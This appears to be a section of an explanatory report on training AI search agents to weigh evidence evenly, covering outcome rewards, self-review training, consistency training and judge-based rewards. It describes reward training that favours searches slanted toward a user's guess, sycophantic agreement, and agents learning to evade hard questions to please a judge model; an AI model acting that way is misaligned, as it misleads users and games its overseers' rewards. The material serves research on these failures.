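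The checklist measures whether the agent has found support for each item, and the checker never lowers a label when a later page contradicts it. For the refund question, the list might contain only "the number of days customers have to return a product". The old policy page supplies that number, so the search ends with the thirty-day answer. Adding "a statement that this policy is in force today" would keep the agent looking until it found the current page.

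A builder could also add an item that requires the agent to complete a search for evidence supporting the opposing answer. This is safer than requiring the evidence itself, because a settled question may have no good opposing evidence, and the agent will then search until it reaches its limit or accept a weak page. If the search finds nothing, the answering model should receive that result along with the pages, because a failed search for counter-evidence is evidence for the claim.

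## Training models to use evidence evenly

An instruction to look for counter-evidence has to go into every prompt, and it made one of Xiao and Yu's models less accurate. Training can change a model's behaviour without such an instruction. Whether training makes the model use evidence more evenly depends on which behaviour it strengthens. Search agents are usually rewarded only for their final answer.

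### Rewarding the correct answer

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever it did in the attempts that scored well. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, applied this to search. An attempt can include several searches with reasoning in between. It ends when the model answers or reaches its limit, and a program then compares the answer with the reference:

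reward = 1 if the final answer matches the reference exactly, otherwise 0.

The model is trained only on the text it wrote, including its queries, and not on the retrieved passages. On seven question sets, the method beat other retrieval methods by an average of 41% with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 20% with a smaller one. The simple reward therefore works well for accuracy, but it doesn't measure how the model chose its evidence.

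Suppose a user correctly guesses that the refund period is fourteen days, and the agent makes four attempts at the question. In its simplest form, GRPO, a common training method, subtracts the average reward of the four attempts from each attempt's reward.

| Search | Answer | Reward | Relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Refund deadline", reads both policies | 14 days | 1 | +0.5 |
| "Fourteen-day refund policy", reads one page that agrees | 14 days | 1 | +0.5 |
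| "Refund deadline", reads both policies, confuses the dates | 30 days | 0 | −0.5 |
| "Refund rules", reads only the old policy | 30 days | 0 | −0.5 |

The neutral query "refund deadline" gets no net credit because one attempt that used it succeeded and the other failed for an unrelated reason. Searching for the user's guess gets half a point, so training makes the slanted search more likely.

The same reward penalises a slanted search that ends in a wrong answer, so what the agent learns depends on the training questions. Suppose that searching for the user's guess leads to the right answer 95% of the time when the guess is right and 20% when it is wrong, while a neutral search succeeds 70% of the time either way. Searching for the guess then earns more reward on average if users are right more than two-thirds of the time ((70 − 20) / (95 − 20)). An agent trained with such users would learn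 a habit that raises its average accuracy but lowers its accuracy for users who guess wrong. If the training questions contain no guesses, training neither rewards nor penalises the habit.

The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a related problem with long reports, where a single score at the end gives little credit or blame to particular choices, such as which evidence to select or cross-check. To address this, a second model estimates the final score at each point in the attempt. This helps locate useful steps, but a slanted query would still get credit if it usually led to a high score.

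### Learning to judge whether a search is complete

An agent can also stop searching before its evidence is complete. *Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question that depended on identifying the oldest Catholic university. An agent trained with Search-R1 assumed that the University of Pennsylvania was Catholic and stopped searching. The paper's own agent kept searching and found Villanova.

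Their method, SARL, adds a review step during training:

1. The agent searches and answers as usual.
2. The same model reviews the search in a separate context. It lists what the question requires, notes what the evidence has settled, and judges the search complete or incomplete.
3. If the search is incomplete, the agent receives the review as a user message and continues.
4. The cycle repeats until a review finds the search complete or the agent reaches 32 turns.

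With n reviews, the total reward is

reward = final-answer reward × 0.8^(n − 1) + 0.5 × review reward.

The review reward is 1 if the answer is right after review, −0.1 if it stays wrong and −2 if a right answer becomes wrong. An agent that answers correctly at first and passes its only review gets a total reward of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. An agent that corrects its answer after the first review and passes a second gets 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3, counting the change from its first answer to its last. The higher reward for being right at first encourages the agent to search thoroughly before it answers. After training, the agent runs without reviews.

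Lee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with SARL and with four earlier methods, using the same 45,000 questions each time. The table shows accuracy on four of their ten test sets and the average over all ten.

| Method | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | FRAMES | BrowseComp-Plus | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 48.4% | 17.2% | 16.6% | 6.8% | 34.2% |
| ASearcher | 52.0% | 16.1% | 17.6% | 9.7% | 34.5% |
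| ReSeek | 43.6% | 15.7% | 13.7% | 1.9% | 30.8% |
| AutoRefine | 35.6% | 8.6% | 6.2% | 0.0% | 26.0% |
| SARL | 61.4% | 27.2% | 26.1% | 10.3% | 42.9% |

On average, SARL scores 8.4 points higher than the best earlier method, a relative gain of 24%. The gains are largest on questions that need several facts. Lee and colleagues report a 27.9% gain on the three hardest sets, but nearly all of it comes from FRAMES. SARL gained 0.6 points on BrowseComp-Plus and tied with ReSeek on GAIA. Training became unstable for ReSeek and AutoRefine at the 32-turn limit, so comparisons with Search-R1 and ASearcher are more informative.

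Reviews alone did not help. Without the review reward and the penalty for repeated reviews, scores peaked midway through training and then fell sharply. With both, the agent made more than six different queries per question by the end of training, over twice as many as with reviews alone.

SARL makes an agent more thorough, but not necessarily more even-handed. A search that has opened only the old refund policy can pass SARL's review, just as it can pass the checklist in *HALT*. The agents ran their own searches, but in fixed Wikipedia collections rather than on the live web, and the test questions contain no guesses from users.

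### Rewards for the evidence an agent finds

A more direct approach is to reward how the model uses evidence. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) notes that rewards based only on the final answer miss shortcuts and invented facts. Its method gives attempts that reach the right answer an extra reward for reasoning that is complete, grounded in sources and connected from one fact to the next. But the slanted search in the refund example also ended with a genuine page that supported the answer, so it could earn much of this reward.

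*Can David Beat Goliath?* (2026) rewards an agent for retrieving the documents a question requires, and weights this reward the same as the one for the final answer. The share of questions for which the agent found all the required documents rose from 18.5% to 27.4% on HotpotQA, but only from 4.8% to 5.5% on MuSiQue. Rewards can therefore change what an agent finds, at least on benchmarks that mark the required documents. But those documents lead to the right answer, so the paper doesn't test whether rewarding an agent for finding opposing evidence would work.

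To reward opposing evidence, a trainer would have to know which side each document supports, as Xiao and Yu do in their invented worlds, and would have to decide when such evidence is worth finding. As with a stopping rule, rewarding the search for opposing evidence is safer than rewarding the evidence itself, but it can teach the model to write queries that look right but return nothing useful. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training agents that write research reports, prompts the agent to compare perspectives and state where sources disagree. Such instructions affect training only to the extent that the reward depends on following them.

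### Learning to test ideas against counterexamples

A model can also learn by imitating better behaviour. Jhaveri and colleagues tried this on the bias they had measured in Wason's number task. Each game starts with three numbers that fit four possible rules, one of which is the hidden rule. For example, −9, 55, −71 fits "all odd", "the middle number is the largest", "mixed signs" and "at least one multiple of three". The model has up to 45 rounds of guessing and testing, and succeeds if any of its guesses is right. Each model played 80 games under each set of instructions.

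The researchers borrowed two instructions from studies of people. "Think in opposites" tells the model to pick a property of the last set and propose a set with the opposite property. "Two rules" is the DAX and MED variant, in which the model guesses one rule for the sets that conform and another for those that don't. These are the averages across their eleven model configurations:

| | No instruction | Think in opposites | Two rules |
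|---|---|---|---|
| Success, six that reason at length | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Success, five that answer directly | 19% | 25% | 13% |
| Clashing sets per agreeing set, six that reason | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Clashing sets per agreeing set, five that answer directly | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The improvement from 42% to 56% that Jhaveri and colleagues report is the average effect of the two instructions on the six reasoning configurations. Models that answered directly gained little from one instruction and got worse with the other. Some reasoning models also wrote more per turn when instructed, which could explain part of their gain. Longer output can't explain all of the improvement, because QwQ-32B wrote less with "think in opposites" and still improved from 50% to 59%.

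The researchers then trained models to behave this way without the instruction. They had a model play 1,600 games with "think in opposites" in its prompt and kept the turns in which it proposed a set, including those from games it never solved. They then removed the instruction from the prompts and trained a model to reproduce these 72,000 turns. The training and test games used different groups of rules.

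To see whether the habit carried over, they used the Blicket test, which developmental psychologists designed for children. Some of the objects in a room, called "blickets", turn on a machine according to a hidden rule, such as "all the blickets must be on the machine". The model chooses which objects to place on the machine and has to work out which ones are blickets and what the rule is.

| Model | Number game | Blicket test |
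|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 21% | 32% |
| … with the instruction | 36% | 40% |
| … trained on its own instructed games | 35% | 34% |
| … trained on Qwen3-32B's ordinary games | 44% | 36% |
| … trained on Qwen3-32B's instructed games | 59% | 38% |
| Qwen3-32B | 41% | 57% |
| … with the instruction | 61% | 86% |
| … trained on its own instructed games | 64% | 77% |

In the number game, training worked about as well as the instruction. The smaller model gained most from imitating the larger one, and more than half of that gain came without the instruction. The training clearly transferred to the Blicket test only for the larger model, whose success rate rose by 20 points. The smaller model's gains of 2 to 6 points could be due to chance.

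The trained models also retried difficult mathematics problems after being told that their answers were wrong. With up to five retries, the smaller model solved 60% of the problems in one competition set, compared with 33% before training. The larger model's gains were too small to distinguish from chance. Because the models were told about their errors, this test measures whether they can find another approach, not whether they can recognise a mistake.

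The experiments show that a model can learn to test its own ideas more severely and sometimes do so on an unfamiliar task. But every test in these games gets an immediate, truthful result, whereas a web search for counter-evidence may return nothing, a false page or five copies of one report. In the games, the model also never has to decide whether to open a source or how far to trust it. No user suggests an answer, so the games can't show whether the model would keep testing its ideas when a user confidently proposes one. Jhaveri and colleagues leave question answering and tool use to future work.

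### Training on documents that conflict

A model that misreads the pages it has can be trained on supplied documents. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *From Evidence to Judgment*, trained four open models on 862 examples, many with documents that disagreed, were out of date or didn't answer the question. The models learned to write a verdict on each document, classify the relation between the sources using Cattan and colleagues' five categories, and then either answer with citations or refuse.

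The training greatly improved the models' decisions about when to refuse. Mishra and colleagues score these decisions from 0 to 1, and a high score requires a model to refuse most unanswerable questions but few answerable ones. On 736 new examples, untrained models scored at most 0.43 and trained models at least 0.83, whichever of three prompts they received.

Training didn't reliably help the models choose the right answer. All four gave it more often with a detailed prompt, by 2 to 13 points, but three gave it less often with a 40-word prompt, by 4 to 7 points. This training therefore suits an assistant whose problem is answering when its documents don't support an answer, but it may do little for one that relies on the wrong page. Its effect on searching wasn't tested, because the models were given their documents.

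*Parameters vs. Context* (2026) addresses conflicts between documents and a model's memory. Its method, TRACE, also trains models in how to read retrieved text rather than how to search for it. It takes correct and incorrect candidate answers from debates between models, along with the points where answers changed, and trains a model to favour the correct answers. The trained models were better at resisting misleading documents.

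### The same answer with and without a suggestion

Consistency training aims to reduce the user's influence on a model's answers. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) recorded a model's answers to multiple-choice questions, then added a user's wrong suggestion to each question and trained the model to give the same answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash and four smaller Google models, none of which used search in the study, became better at resisting wrong suggestions without losing accuracy on ordinary questions.

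This method uses the model's own answers as its targets, so it needs no new reference answers. But it rewards a model for sticking to its first answer even when that answer is wrong and the user is right. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, tested four versions of the method on two small models, again without search. Before training, on questions the models got wrong without a suggestion, they followed both correct and incorrect suggestions more than half the time. Training reduced the influence of both kinds by about the same amount.

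The training data help explain this. About 80% of the suggestions were wrong, and even when a suggestion was right, the training target was often the model's own wrong answer (144 of 239 cases for one model). Ignoring every suggestion was therefore the easiest way to do well in training. The protection also depended on where the suggestion appeared. In training it always came before the question, and when it came at the end of the prompt instead, two of the four methods removed less than a tenth of its harmful influence.

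Training a model to resist user pressure can also make it less responsive to real evidence. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained four small models to keep correct answers when a user objected without giving a reason. On a set of fact-checking questions, the training reduced how often Llama 3.1 8B gave in by 32.9 percentage points. But it also reduced how often the model corrected a wrong initial answer after receiving a reference note with the evidence, by 53.7 points.

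As a remedy, they trained models for both behaviours at once. On the same questions, Llama then gave in 26.4 points less often and corrected itself 0.9 points more often, so it kept most of the benefit without the damage. But in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, joint training failed to improve both behaviours.

A model's resistance to users' false claims and its openness to evidence may be hard to separate because both depend on a general tendency to accept new information. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* found a correlation of 0.90 across open-weight models between accepting users' false claims and accepting useful information, including when prompts or changes to the models' internal activity discouraged sycophancy. A team that trains its assistant only on examples where the user guesses wrong should therefore expect it to reject some correct guesses too.

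### Equal treatment of opposing views

Questions about values have no reference answer, so training has to compare responses to opposite requests. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) paired topics such as socialism and capitalism and asked a model to argue for and against each. They gave the model one score for writing about both topics in the same tone and with the same caveats, and another for giving substantive help with each request.

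A model can score well on balance by hedging on everything, or on helpfulness by agreeing with whatever the prompt implies, so Phan and colleagues trained for both. They multiplied the balance reward by a helpfulness score so that an evasive answer would get no reward. Qwen3-14B's balance score rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and its helpfulness score from 51.6% to 95.1%. GPT-5.5 scored 38.0% on balance and 76.3% on helpfulness. The models wrote without searching, so the test doesn't show whether the training would make their searches more balanced.

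During training, the judge compares each answer with a left-leaning and a right-leaning example and gives the highest reward to answers midway between them. This is reasonable for disputes about values, but it rewards false balance when one side's factual claim is much better supported.

### What developers say they train for

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish aims for how their models should handle contested questions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company intends its models to behave. In a post on an earlier version, OpenAI encouraged thoughtful answers to politically sensitive questions "without promoting any particular agenda". That version also barred models from steering users by stressing or leaving out particular viewpoints, according to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*. On climate policy, for instance, a model should give both economic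 and environmental arguments. OpenAI has since revised the Spec, so that wording may no longer apply.

Anthropic says it trains its model Claude to treat political viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and rigour. It rewards responses that reflect chosen character traits, then reinforces those traits with instructions in each conversation on Claude.ai. It tests for even treatment by giving a model paired requests from opposing political positions and comparing the responses. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reported that the company acknowledges there is no agreed definition of political bias and no agreed way to measure it.

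These aims concern what an answer contains. An assistant could search for evidence on only one side, fill in the other from memory, and still give both equal depth. A paired comparison of the finished answers wouldn't reveal this.

### Learning to please the judge

When a language model assigns the reward, training can exploit that model's mistakes. In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 graded 250 prompts as a second judge. It sometimes rated a pair of responses as even-handed when one of them looked neutral but didn't engage with the request. An agent trained on such grades could learn to politely avoid difficult questions.

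*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) counts one form of uneven evidence use as sycophancy towards people outside the conversation, in which a model hedges on a correct claim to avoid seeming dismissive of their views. Including settled questions in the training set would reveal this habit, if the reward penalises unnecessary hedging.

Other judges err in the opposite direction. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) examined five reward models, which score responses during training. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was stated with doubt. When correct answers expressed doubt, the reward models' accuracy at picking them fell by an average of 22.6%. Training with such a judge can encourage an agent to leave out the conflict it found. The researchers could reduce this bias by removing one pattern from the reward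 models' internal activity, but the same method did little to reduce the models' bias toward agreeing with users.

Phan and colleagues trained with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge and tested with GPT-5.5, so their model couldn't score well just by learning the quirks of the training judge. Using a second judge gives less protection against errors that both judges make. For a search agent, the trainer can also check the log and give credit for an opposing argument only if the agent had opened a page that makes it. The agent then can't earn the reward by adding objections from memory.
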